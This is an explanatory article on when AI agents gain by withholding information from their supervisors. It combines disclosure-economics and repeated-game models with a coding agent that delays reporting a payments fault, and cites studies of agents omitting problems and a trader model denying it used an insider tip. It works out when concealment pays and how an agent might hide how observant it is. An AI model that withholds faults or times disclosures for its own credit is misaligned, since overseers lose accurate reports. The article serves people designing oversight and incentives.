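# When AI agents gain by withholding information for later use

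## What it means to withhold information for later use

An AI agent withholds information for later use when it keeps relevant information from someone who could act on it, and the agent stands to gain by revealing or using that information later. The choice arises for agents that work over many steps or take on one task after another, because an agent that acts only once has no later chance to use what it withheld.

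Suppose a company puts a coding agent (a language model that reads, edits and runs software with little supervision) on a project lasting several months. In the second week, the agent finds a serious fault in the payments code. It can include the fault in that day's progress report for a little credit, or wait until final testing to report it, when the company scores agents on the serious faults they catch and decides which agents to keep for the next project. Waiting would earn the agent more credit, but in the meantime someone else may find the fault, the company may replace the agent, or the supervisor may work out that the agent knew all along.

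Coding agents already leave important information out of their reports, though not necessarily to gain from it later. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had noticed that, on some sites, a user who changed a password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not convey the problem. Across 37 coding tasks, agents correctly answered 93.6% of direct questions about the state of their work, while a reader who had only the reports could answer 52.0%. This gap doesn't show why the agents left information out. Any report omits some things, and much of the missing information concerned matters that the agents had mentioned in too little detail. To show that an agent is withholding information for later use,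 a researcher would have to change what the agent stands to gain later and see whether its omissions change too.

### Withholding and lying

Withholding means not revealing relevant information that one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. This definition requires a statement, so a "lie of omission" is not a lie. The coding agent that leaves the fault out of its report has not lied, but it would be lying if it wrote "no known faults".

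Silence can count as a statement if the parties have agreed on what it means. The encyclopedia's example is a 1987 Californian case in which a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. A company could similarly rule that leaving the "known faults" box empty on a reporting form counts as stating that there are none. An agent that knew of a fault and left the box empty would then be making a false statement.

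The psychologist Paul Ekman counts withholding information with intent to deceive as lying, which makes lying the same as intentional deception. The philosopher Thomas Carson replies in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition of lying requires an insincere statement. Distinguishing lying from withholding is also useful in practice, because a supervisor can check a false statement against the record but has no statement to check when information is omitted.

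Deception can include silence. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that one person can deceive another by omission, for instance by failing to correct a false belief. Others answer that keeping people "in the dark" leaves them ignorant rather than mistaken. Whether the coding agent's silence is deceptive depends largely on what the supervisor believes. A supervisor who has never thought about the payments code is ignorant of the fault, but one who believes the code is sound, and whom the agent could easily correct, is deceived on Chisholm and Feehan's account. An agent can also mislead with a true sentence, such as "all existing tests pass" when no existing test covers the fault.

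An agent that withholds information may say something false when asked about it. In one experiment in *When Agents Collude* (2026), a small language model acting as a trader bought shares on an insider tip about a merger. Its report to the manager cited public market data and left out the tip. When the manager asked whether it had known about the merger beforehand, the model did not deny the tip outright, but it wrote that its decisions rested "solely on the publicly available market data", which was false because it had traded on the tip.

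Studies differ in how carefully they separate these cases. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment with AI traders who hold private signals, a language model judges whether each public comment truthfully reveals the trader's signal, avoids disclosing it, or states its opposite. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups omission, distortion and fabrication together as "strategic information withholding or misreporting". A misconduct rate for that combined category would not show how often agents only omitted information.

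### Silence for other reasons

When an agent leaves information out, the reason is usually unrelated to later gain. An agent cannot withhold what it never noticed. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software in stages, the agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. An agent is also not withholding information it has forgotten, such as a fault it found in week two that has left no trace in its notes or working memory by the time it reports in week ten.

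Agents also withhold information to protect someone's privacy. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, built a simulated workplace chat in which four employees have their personal agents divide up work for them. Two of the agents know from private messages that their employee avoids a particular colleague, and they have to justify their preferences without revealing this. Of the 135 agents that pursued the preference, 107 either made false claims or passed off some true consideration as their actual reason. The agents were keeping a confidence and had no stake in a later round, but most still misled their colleagues because they had to give an explanation.

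Instructions can also explain a delay. If the supervisor has asked an agent to report faults only at the end of each stage, the agent is following instructions when it waits until then.

An agent may also withhold information when it bargains on a user's behalf. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that an agent needs to share to complete a task from information that the other side could exploit. In a rental negotiation, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget and lease constraints, which the paper treats as a failure. Training agents with a reward equal to the usefulness of a reply minus half of a leakage score cut leakage per reply by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with 8 billion parameters. Such an agent withholds information from the other side to benefit the person it works for, whereas the coding agent withholds it from the people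 it works for.

### Evidence, talk and time

The coding agent's potential gain from the fault depends partly on whether it can prove that the fault exists. Hard evidence is information that its holder can show or hide but cannot fake, such as a failing test that anyone can rerun. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) uses the standard economic model of such evidence, in which the sender may name any set of possibilities that includes the truth. An agent that has found a serious fault can say "serious", or "minor or serious", or nothing informative, but it cannot say "minor".

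Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check, such as a remark that the payments code "feels fragile". *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as talk that does not directly affect payoffs, though it can affect them indirectly because people respond to what they hear.

Farrell and Rabin also give an example of someone who gains by keeping quiet. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and her prospective employer does not. If she reveals it before she is hired, the employer hires her for that task at a lower salary, which gives Sally a payoff of 2 and the employer 5. If she says nothing, the employer can expect only 1.5 from guessing between the tasks, so it does better to hire her as a manager and let her choose, which gives each of them 3. Silence therefore raises Sally's payoff by 1 and lowers the employer's by 2. In another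 equilibrium, Sally reveals everything, but this requires the employer to treat even a refusal to speak as naming one of the tasks, which Farrell and Rabin find implausible.

The terms for time come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some of its actions more than others.

- An **episode** is the set of actions that share a reward. It need not match one conversation or one project. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, defines it by the span of time over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring consequences, and that span can be shorter than the task appears to be.
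- The **return** is the sum of present and later rewards that training credits to an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on.
- The **discount factor** is the γ in that formula, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward by one more step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reads it as a probability: γ is the chance that the task continues for another step.
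- The **horizon** is how far ahead an agent's choices take consequences into account. With γ at 0 the agent is myopic and gives no weight to anything after the next reward.
- The **termination rule** decides when a task or episode ends. The end may come at a fixed last step, by chance, or through something the agent does, such as marking the work complete.

### The arithmetic of holding back

Five quantities are enough for a first account of the coding agent's choice, all of them measured by what they are worth to the agent:

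- D is the value of reporting now.
- V is the value of reporting later, if the plan works.
- p is the probability that the agent is still in place at the later date and that the gain still counts for it.
- c is the probability that nobody else has found the fault by then.
- S is the expected cost of silence, in suspicion or penalties.

An agent that reports now collects D and avoids S. An agent that waits pays S for a chance at V. Holding back therefore pays when

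p × c × V > D + S.

Multiplying p by c assumes that the two are independent, which means the company is no more likely to replace the agent when someone else finds the fault.

Let D = 10, V = 30, c = 0.7 and S = 4. The agent then does better by reporting now unless waiting is worth more than D + S = 14. If p is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 30 = 16.8, so the agent withholds the fault. If p is 0.6, waiting is worth 12.6, so the agent reports it. The agent's choice changes at p = 2/3. If staying silent lost the agent nothing (S = 0), the choice would change at about p = 0.48, and the agent would withhold the fault at p = 0.6 as well.

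Discounting alone can produce that difference in p. With a discount factor of 0.95 per stage of the project, a reward four stages away keeps about 81% of its value, and one ten stages away keeps about 60%. So if c stays at 0.7, the agent would hold the fault back if testing is four stages away but report it at once if testing is ten stages away. In practice c would fall as well, since a longer wait gives other people more time to find the fault. The right value of p for a real system depends on which later gains its training counts.

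In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when a government should risk a secret asset, such as a cracked code or a double agent, and when it should save the asset for a more important event. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted his model to undisclosed weaknesses in an opponent's computers. In their model, the stakes vary from year to year, and the owner of the asset chooses how high they must be to justify using it. "Persistence" is the probability that the asset survives a year if its owner does not use it, and "Stealth" is the probability that it survives being used. In one example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, a payoff next year is worth 90% of the same payoff this year, and Stealth is half of Persistence. The best policy is then to use the asset straight away, even on a roll of one, if Persistence is 10%, but to wait for a four or higher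 if Persistence is 100%.

A report to a supervisor is like an asset with zero Stealth, because the agent cannot reveal the same fault to the same person twice. Under Axelrod and Iliev's formula, the holder of such an asset should wait when the discount factor times Persistence times the value of still having the asset exceeds the gain from using it today. This is the inequality above without S, with the discount factor in place of p and Persistence in place of c. Unlike V, their value for the asset includes the option of waiting again. Their formula has no counterpart to S. An enemy expects secrets and cannot penalise the mere keeping of one, but a supervisor may have both a right to the information and the means to punish an agent for withholding it.

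The inequality is simplified in that it allows only two dates, treats the report as all or nothing, and assumes that the agent knows the numbers. It also holds the numbers fixed, though each depends on how other people respond. A company that pays more for early reports raises D, and one that assigns a second reviewer lowers c. If the agent has only cheap talk to offer, D and V both depend on whether anyone believes it. Silence can also raise V. If the other programmers keep building on the faulty payments code, the fault becomes more serious, and the agent that finally reports it appears to have rescued the project. S is perhaps the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what the supervisor infers from hearing nothing.

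## What silence costs, and when waiting to disclose pays

Economists have studied what an audience infers from silence since about 1980, mostly with models in which a firm's manager knows something that investors do not and wants them to value the firm highly. The same reasoning applies to the coding agent if the example changes slightly. The agent earned credit for reporting the fault in the payments code, but now suppose it has tested a module it wrote itself, so a low score counts against it. The score is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the supervisor rates the agent at the score they expect the module to have. The agent can show the test record or leave it out but cannot alter it, so the record is hard evidence.

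### When everyone speaks

Assume that the supervisor knows the agent has run the test, and that showing the score has no drawback apart from its effect on the agent's rating. If agents never showed their scores, the supervisor would rate each of them at the average, 0.5. Every agent above 0.5 would then do better by showing its score. Once those agents do so, only agents below 0.5 stay silent, so the supervisor lowers the rating for silence to 0.25. Agents between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by showing their scores, which lowers the rating for silence to 0.125. This continues until the rating for silence reaches 0. Every agent except the very worst then shows its score, and the worst gains nothing by hiding its own.

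Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the result in 1981. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. The salesman may report the data exactly, vaguely or not at all, but may not report anything false. The proof runs as follows:

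1. The salesman could always reveal everything. Whatever he reports instead must therefore leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would.
2. The buyer understands the salesman's motives, so the buyer's estimates are right on average.
3. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can never be too high. Every report must therefore leave the buyer with the same estimate as the full data would.

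Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is as bad as it could be, given what the salesman says. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it only just meets it.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The audience knows that the speaker has evidence. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
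- Showing the evidence is free.
- The speaker cannot fake it.
- The audience knows which way the speaker wants to push its beliefs.
- The audience can take in everything the speaker might show.
- The audience thinks through what silence implies and acts on it.
- There is no later occasion on which the speaker could do better.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's many observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A supervisor who reads a one-page summary of an agent's work over a month is in a similar position. The agent can leave out most of what it knows without arousing special suspicion, because nobody would expect the summary to include everything.

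### When showing the evidence costs something

If showing the test record lowers an agent's payoff by c, some agents will stay silent. Let t be the score at which an agent is indifferent between showing its record and staying silent. Agents with scores below t stay silent, so the supervisor rates silent agents at their average score, t/2. An agent with score t gets t − c by showing its record and t/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when t = 2c. If c is 0.1, agents with scores below 0.2 stay silent, and if c is 0.5 or more, no agent shows its record.

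The supervisor in this example correctly takes silence to mean a low score, and estimates that score at 0.1. An agent with a score of 0.15 still stays silent, because correcting the estimate would gain it only 0.05, which is less than the cost of disclosing.

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published a model of this kind in 1983. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, restates it for a firm with private news about next year's demand for its product. Disclosure costs the firm a fixed amount, perhaps because competitors can use the news to plan their own production. The firm discloses only if the news is good enough, and the threshold rises with the cost. If disclosure costs nothing, the threshold falls to the worst possible news, so the firm always discloses. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, quote an example from Verrecchia's original paper in which the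 United Auto Workers wanted to make fewer concessions after Chrysler's chairman announced that the company's fortunes had improved.

A coding agent would face different costs. It may have to spend time turning a rough observation into a test that others can rerun, or the supervisor may halt its other work while someone investigates the report. A supervisor who answers every report with a long questionnaire raises c and will receive fewer reports. A good score may also lead the supervisor to demand more of the agent later, a cost discussed in the section on hiding ability.

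### When the supervisor doesn't know whether there is evidence

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release information that competitors couldn't use, such as a forecast of annual earnings. In Dye's model, disclosure costs the firm nothing, but investors do not know whether the manager has any information to disclose. A silent manager may therefore have bad news or no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the model.

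For the coding agent, let q be the probability that it has run the test, and let x* be the threshold below which an agent that has a score hides it. The supervisor hears nothing in two cases:

- The agent has no score. This has probability 1 − q, and the module's expected score is then 1/2.
- The agent is hiding a score below x*. This has probability q × x*, and the average score is then x*/2.

The supervisor's rating for silence is the average over both cases, weighted by their probabilities:

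[(1 − q)/2 + q(x*)²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qx*].

An agent with a score of exactly x* must be indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet, so x* must equal this rating. Multiplying out gives

q(x*)² + 2(1 − q)x* − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is

x* = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, set up the same equation for values that follow a normal distribution.

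With q = 0.75, √(1 − q) is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Agents with scores below 1/3 stay silent, and the supervisor rates every silent agent at 1/3. Half of the silent agents are hiding a score, and the rest have none. For any q, the supervisor hears nothing with probability √(1 − q), and the share of silent agents that are hiding a score is 1 − √(1 − q).

| Chance that the agent has a score (q) | Threshold, and rating for silence | Chance of silence | Share of silent agents hiding a score |
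|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% |

As q, the supervisor's probability that the agent has a score, approaches 1, the threshold falls to 0 and all agents with scores disclose them. But the threshold falls slowly. When q is close to 1, it is roughly the square root of 1 − q, so the supervisor has to cut its doubt to a quarter to halve the threshold. Even when the supervisor is 99% sure that the agent has a score, about one in eleven agents with scores still hide them.

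Verrecchia's survey includes a simpler version that keeps the weights in the average at q and 1 − q even after the agent stays silent. With uniform scores and q = 0.75, that gives a threshold of 0.2, which is too low. Agents with good scores would have spoken, so silence makes it more likely that the agent has nothing to show, and the supervisor should judge silence less harshly.

Dye's model also gives a value for the suspicion in S, the expected cost of silence. A supervisor with no suspicion would rate a silent agent at 0.5. Suspicion lowers that rating by about 0.17 at q = 0.75 and by about 0.41 at q = 0.99.

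### Waiting for a better moment

In a long project, the chance q that the agent has evidence grows with time. Suppose an agent that hasn't yet run the test has a 50% chance of running it each week, and the supervisor never learns when it runs the test. At the end of weeks one to four, q is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, and the threshold for showing a score is 0.41, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.20. An agent that gets a score of 0.3 in the first week will hide it for two weeks and show it in the third. It can do this without a long-term plan, by choosing what is best for its rating each week, because the rating for silence keeps falling until the score is worth showing.

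An agent that looks ahead has further reasons to wait. Guttman and his co-authors studied a manager who can learn up to two facts about a firm over two periods and who cares about the share price in both. They compared two managers who each disclose the same single fact, one in the first period and the other in the second. In the model, the final price is at least as high for the manager who discloses late, although one might expect investors to favor the early one, who seems less likely to be hiding something.

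To see why, suppose the coding agent can test both the security and the speed of its module, and by the end of the second week it has shown only a good security score. The supervisor wonders whether it is hiding a speed score. If the agent showed the security score in the first week, a hidden speed score could be anything too low to be worth adding. If it showed the security score only in the second week, the supervisor can rule out a little more. The agent might have had the speed score in the first week, before it had the security score, and it would have shown that speed score then if doing so was better than showing nothing. Since it showed nothing that week, the supervisor can rule out that it had a middling speed score at that point.

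Ruling out these scores lowers the score the supervisor expects if the agent is hiding one, but it also makes it less likely that the agent is hiding one. The supervisor's overall estimate of the speed rises, because every score ruled out was below that estimate. The agent would show any score above it in the second week anyway. For example, suppose the supervisor considers three cases equally likely: the agent has no speed score and the expected speed is 50 out of 100, the agent is hiding a score of 25, or the agent is hiding a score of 15. The average is 30. If the timing rules out the hidden 25, the average of the remaining two cases is 32.5.

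This advantage applies only to the final rating. An agent that waits to disclose a good score gets the rating for silence until it does, so how long it waits depends on how much it cares about its rating in each period. In a 2012 version of *Not Only What But also When*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz find that managers who give more weight to the early price disclose more often in the first period. They suggest these might be managers who expect to leave soon, or whose firm is about to issue shares or may be taken over.

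News from other sources can also make waiting worthwhile. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) studies a firm that may hold private information while investors wait for related public news. Disclosure is irreversible, so a firm that discloses before the news gives up the chance that the news will raise its price by more than its own information would have.

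Suppose the coding agent has a score of 0.45 and the supervisor rates silence at 0.40. Next week, an outside audit of similar modules will move the rating for silence to 0.60 or 0.30, with equal probability. If the agent shows its score now, it gets 0.45 in both weeks, because the supervisor no longer needs the audit to judge its module. If it waits, it gets 0.40 this week. Next week it gets 0.60 by staying silent after a good audit or 0.45 by showing its score after a bad one, for an average of 0.525. Waiting therefore loses 0.05 this week and gains an average of 0.075 next week.

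The agent in this example speaks only after a bad audit. Acharya and his co-authors find the same pattern in their model, where bad market news can trigger immediate disclosure and good market news slows it. In a summary of the paper, Acharya describes a possible "information blackout" before the public news, when firms disclose nothing voluntarily. He connects the result with evidence that firms in the same industry tend to issue earnings warnings together, while good news does not cluster. Because a clean audit gives agents a reason to stay quiet, a supervisor who commissions one should not count their silence as separate reassurance.

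The outside source may also be unreliable. Guttman, Kremer and a coauthor (2024) model news that may be real or fake. The manager must decide whether to disclose before knowing what the news is, and accurate news is more likely when the manager is informed. Their model has two thresholds instead of one. An informed manager always discloses above the upper threshold, never discloses below the lower one, and chooses at random in between.

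In all these models, the audience can verify a disclosure immediately, but some evidence takes longer to check. A claim that the payments code fails under heavy traffic may need a week of trials, and an agent that makes the claim a day before the release decision leaves no time for them. An agent with weak evidence may delay for that reason. Disclosing early exposes the evidence to more scrutiny, and accepting that scrutiny makes the agent more credible. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin studied this trade-off between credibility and scrutiny in 2018. When checking is slow, a supervisor has reason to distrust a late report, even though in Guttman's model the late disclosure should be read more favorably than the early one.

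### When the facts keep changing

*Voluntary Disclosure with Evolving News* (Aghamolla and An, 2019) differs from the cases so far by letting the hidden fact change while the agent decides when to reveal it. In the model, a manager learns the firm's underlying profitability in each of two periods and can disclose it each time at a cost. Profitability in the second period is κ times its earlier value plus a random change, where 0 < κ ≤ 1. Between the two periods, investors also see the firm's dividends, which give them a rough idea of how it was doing.

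Disclosing early makes it safer for a manager to stay silent later. If the manager reports a good figure in the first period and then says nothing in the second, investors start from the reported figure and assume that profitability is still fairly good. If it has fallen, the manager can stay silent and let investors rely on the old report, and if it has risen, the manager can disclose again. If the manager says nothing in the first period, investors group the firm with all the others that stayed silent. Good dividends then help only a little, because a manager with excellent figures would already have disclosed them.

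As a result, managers disclose too much. At the threshold, a manager discloses in the first period, even though silence would have brought a higher price then, so that staying silent later will lower the price less. In the model, disclosure in one period also makes disclosure in the next less likely. The opposite happens in the models of Acharya and Guttman, where the value is fixed and staying silent now lets the manager disclose later.

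A coding agent can save news of a fault for later because a fault that nobody touches doesn't change, whereas a project's progress changes every week. If the agent reports in the second week that the project is 40% complete and ahead of schedule, it can let several bad weeks pass before its silence looks odd. An early, frank progress report therefore shouldn't reassure a supervisor too much about later weeks without a report.

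*The Kind of Silence* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2022) gives a similar warning based on a different argument. In its model, managers receive news at random times before a compulsory report. They can be "candid" and report all of it, or "sparing" and report only news above a threshold. Investors think better of a silent firm if they believe its manager is candid, because silence then probably means there is no news. But a candid manager has to report the bad news that a sparing one would hide.

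When news is rare, a manager's best policy can be to stay candid throughout. When news is more frequent, the manager may start out candid and become sparing as the compulsory report approaches, switching earlier if news is more frequent still. For some parameter values, starting out sparing and becoming candid later is also an equilibrium. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski conclude that investors should consider how much time a manager has left as well as how candid the manager has been. A supervisor who trusts an agent because of its good reporting record faces the same problem if the agent will soon have no further use for that trust.

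### Penalties for keeping quiet

The suspicion in Dye's model falls on all silent agents, including those with nothing to hide, whereas a penalty falls only on an agent caught hiding something. In 2012, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia, after four employees told the government about two internal studies that the company had concealed. In *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, Dye (2013) argues that even firms with a legal duty to disclose weigh the penalty for getting caught against the gain from silence.

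Marinovic and Varas model this calculation over time. A firm is either sound or damaged, and only the manager sees when its condition changes. The share price equals the probability that investors give to the firm being sound, and the manager benefits for as long as the price stays high. Proving that the firm is sound costs money, but admitting damage is free. While the firm is damaged, outside news exposes it at an average rate of μ per unit of time, and a manager who was hiding the damage then pays a penalty θ. Hiding therefore costs an average of μ × θ per unit of time.

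A large group of honest managers makes hiding damage more attractive. If investors believed that every manager admits damage at once, they would take silence as proof that a firm was sound, its price would jump, and a manager with a damaged firm would gain a great deal by keeping quiet. So unless penalties are very large, managers with damaged firms cannot all speak immediately in equilibrium. When the damage is permanent and proving soundness is expensive enough, they wait until the price p has drifted down to μθ, where the benefit of hiding equals its cost. From then on they admit the damage at random times, just often enough to hold the price of silent firms constant.

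Suppose a supervisor's full confidence is worth 1 per week to the coding agent, and a hidden fault in its module has a 5% chance of being discovered each week. If the penalty for discovery equals 8 weeks of full confidence, μθ is 0.4, and the agent hides the fault until the supervisor's confidence falls to 40%, if it ever does. For the agent to disclose the fault immediately, μθ must reach 1, which requires a penalty equal to 20 weeks of full confidence. If better checks raised the weekly chance of discovery to 20%, a penalty equal to 5 weeks would be enough.

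Penalties also make investors think better of silent firms, because investors know that hiding damage is risky. Managers of sound firms then no longer need to pay to prove that nothing is wrong. Marinovic and Varas find that managers can even be better off with heavy penalties than with none, because they save that cost. A supervisor who punishes hidden faults severely should expect fewer demonstrations that everything is working.

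A manager waits longer to disclose damage to a firm if the firm may recover. The manager keeps waiting even after the losses from hiding the damage exceed the gains, hoping that there will soon be nothing to admit. A coding agent that expects to fix its own error before anyone finds it has the same reason to wait.

Many penalties grow with the length of the delay. Marinovic and Varas extend the model to a case where the manager also faces a penalty for confessing late, though it is no larger than the penalty for getting caught. The manager then confesses after a fixed delay. The delay is shorter when the penalty for getting caught is much larger than the penalty for confessing, or when the penalty for confessing rises quickly each day. Simply punishing late reports more can therefore have opposing effects. Adding the same fixed amount to the penalty for every confession narrows the gap between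 the two penalties, which lengthens the delay. A penalty that starts near zero and rises every day gives the agent a reason to confess today instead of tomorrow.

A known end date also affects when managers disclose. Marinovic and Varas consider a drug whose patent will expire. Early on, a good reputation is so valuable that the manager hides bad news despite the penalty. As the patent runs out, reputation becomes less valuable, and disclosures cluster before the end. In a numerical example with a patent lasting 3 periods, no manager discloses before time 1.29, and from 2.45 onwards every manager discloses immediately. With a patent lasting 1 period, these times are 0.23 and 0.45.

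In a version of Marinovic and Varas's model where a whistle-blower replaces outside news, some concealment always remains, however large the penalty. The whistle-blower pays to investigate and earns a reward for each proven case. If no manager ever hid anything, the whistle-blower would find nothing and stop looking, and managers would then gain by hiding information again. The whistle-blower starts to investigate only when the probability that the firm is sound falls to 1 − k/b, where k is the cost of investigating and b is the reward. If the reward is five times the cost, the threshold is 80%. A company would face the same limit if it paid a reviewer for each hidden fault found, but not if it paid the reviewer a fixed wage to keep looking.

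### What the supervisor knows the agent has seen

For an AI agent, q is the supervisor's estimate of how likely the agent is to have seen the evidence. The *FeatureArc* results suggest that q should be low for earlier errors in a coding project, and when q is low, silence barely lowers the agent's rating. In the example with uniform scores, a supervisor who set q at 5% would lower a silent agent's rating only from 0.5 to 0.494. If the supervisor came to believe that agents notice 90% of such errors, the rating would fall to 0.24. Silence lowers an agent's rating more when the agent appears more observant, which gives the agent a reason to hide how observant it is.

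The supervisor of a coding agent can often learn more than an investor can. Dye's result depends on managers being unable to prove that they know nothing, but a complete log shows whether the agent ran a test. If the agent ran the test, q is 1 for that test, and the supervisor can treat a missing result as the worst possible one. If the agent didn't run it, there is no result to withhold, so the supervisor has no reason to penalize its silence. The agent can still avoid an unfavorable result by not running the test.

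Logs are less useful for things the agent only read. A log may show that the agent opened the file containing the payments fault, along with 3,000 others, but not that it recognised the fault. The value of q is then between 0 and 1, and as the table shows, even a little doubt allows a good deal of hiding.

The supervisor also has to act on what silence implies. If the supervisor rates every silent agent at 0.5, whatever the log shows, agents with scores below 0.5 can hide them without penalty. People may often make this mistake with software, since they are used to programs that report nothing when nothing is wrong.

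The payments fault needs a different remedy because it is good news for the agent, which is saving it for later. A supervisor who has never heard of the fault doesn't think less of the agent for not mentioning it, so suspicion adds little to S. The harm to the agent comes later, if the supervisor finds out that it knew about the fault in the second week and reported it only in final testing. In Guttman's model, investors never learn when the manager obtained the information, so they cannot tell a late disclosure from a late discovery. A penalty that grows with the delay requires a record of when the agent first recognised the fault.

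## How the number of rounds and the way a task ends change the best moment

An agent can reveal what it knows by acting on it. If the coding agent routes its new code around the payments module, a colleague who reads the changes may work out that the module has a fault. The agent can use its knowledge now and reveal it, or act as if it knew nothing and save the knowledge for later. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe this as a trade-off between a short-term gain and a "long-term informed advantage". The better choice depends on how many rounds are left and what ends them.

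### One secret, several rounds

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this choice in a series of reports in the 1960s, beginning with one on gradual disarmament in 1966. Sorin describes the reports in a review of the book that collects them. In their basic model, two players repeatedly play the same game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and only one player knows which game it is.

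*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) illustrates the model with a small example. The game has two equally likely states, and the state never changes during play. In each round, the informed player, who knows the state, picks T or B, while the opponent picks L or R. The informed player earns 1 for T and L in state 1 or B and R in state 2, and nothing otherwise. After each round both players see the choices, but the opponent does not see the payoffs. The informed player is like a thief who knows which of two safes holds the money, and the opponent is like a guard who can watch only one safe each night.

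If there is only one round, the informed player should use the secret by picking T in state 1 and B in state 2. The opponent doesn't know the state, so any choice it makes is wrong half the time, and the informed player earns 1/2 on average. But if there are more rounds, the opponent can infer the state from the informed player's choice. It can then pick R in state 1 or L in state 2 in every later round, and the informed player earns nothing in those rounds.

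The informed player could instead ignore the secret and toss a coin between T and B. This earns 1/4 per round whatever the opponent does, and the opponent learns nothing. With two rounds, the informed player can toss a coin in the first and use the secret in the second, for a total of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, compared with 1/2 for using the secret straight away. With n rounds, waiting until the last round to use the secret earns (n − 1)/4 + 1/2 = (n + 1)/4.

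We can check whether any other plan does better by working backwards from the last round, a method called backward induction. In the last round, the informed player has no reason to save its advantage, so it uses whatever is left. That determines how much each belief the opponent might hold after the second-to-last round is worth to the informed player, and therefore what it should do in that round. Repeating this step gives the best play in each earlier round. Renault states this as a formula in which the value of n + 1 rounds is the payoff in the first round plus the value of n rounds starting from the opponent's new belief.

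| Rounds | Use the secret at once | Wait for the last round | Best possible play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.29 |

With four rounds, the informed player does slightly better by leaking a little information at the start. In the first round it picks the action that suits the true state with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2, which raises its payoff in that round from 1/4 to 2/7. The opponent then gives one of the states a probability of 4/7. This small leak doesn't reduce the later payoff, because the last three rounds yield 1 in total whether the opponent's belief is 1/2 or 4/7. The total over all four rounds is 9/7, or about 1.29.

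A secret is worth less per round as the game gets longer. In this game, Renault's bound implies that the best average payoff over n rounds is at most 1/4 + 1/√n. Over 100 rounds, a player who ignores the secret earns 25 in total, and using it can add at most 10.

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had people play simple games of this type in a laboratory. In line with the theory, the value of information fell as the number of repetitions rose. The subjects adjusted their use of the information to the type and length of the game, but they could not ignore it completely even when that was the best policy. If AI agents have the same weakness, they will reveal more information than is optimal.

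### How much to reveal in a very long game

Aumann and Maschler's main theorem gives the informed player's average payoff when the game is very long. Let p be the probability that the opponent assigns to state 1, and let u(p) be what the informed player can earn per round if it ignores what it knows. In the example above, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is 1/2. The concave envelope of u, written cav u, is the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph of u and never bends upwards, like a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. As the number of rounds grows, the value per round approaches cav u(p).

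The informed player can earn this much because it can control what the opponent believes. It can let its first action depend partly on the state, and so move the opponent's belief from p to any set of new beliefs whose average is p. If it then reveals nothing more, it earns u at whichever belief results. The best average it can reach this way is the height of the string at p.

The informed player cannot earn more in the long run because the opponent's belief cannot keep moving. Each use of the secret moves that belief, on average, closer to certainty about one state or the other, and it can move only so far. After enough rounds the belief barely changes, so the informed player's actions can hardly depend on the secret any more, and the player earns no more than u at the belief the opponent has reached.

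Depending on the shape of u, the best policy may be to reveal everything, nothing or part of the secret. Renault gives an example of each:

- **Reveal everything.** The informed player loses 1 if it picks B against R in state 1 or T against L in state 2, and the payoff is otherwise 0. Knowing the state, it can avoid every loss by picking T in state 1 and B in state 2, and it doesn't matter that the opponent works out why.
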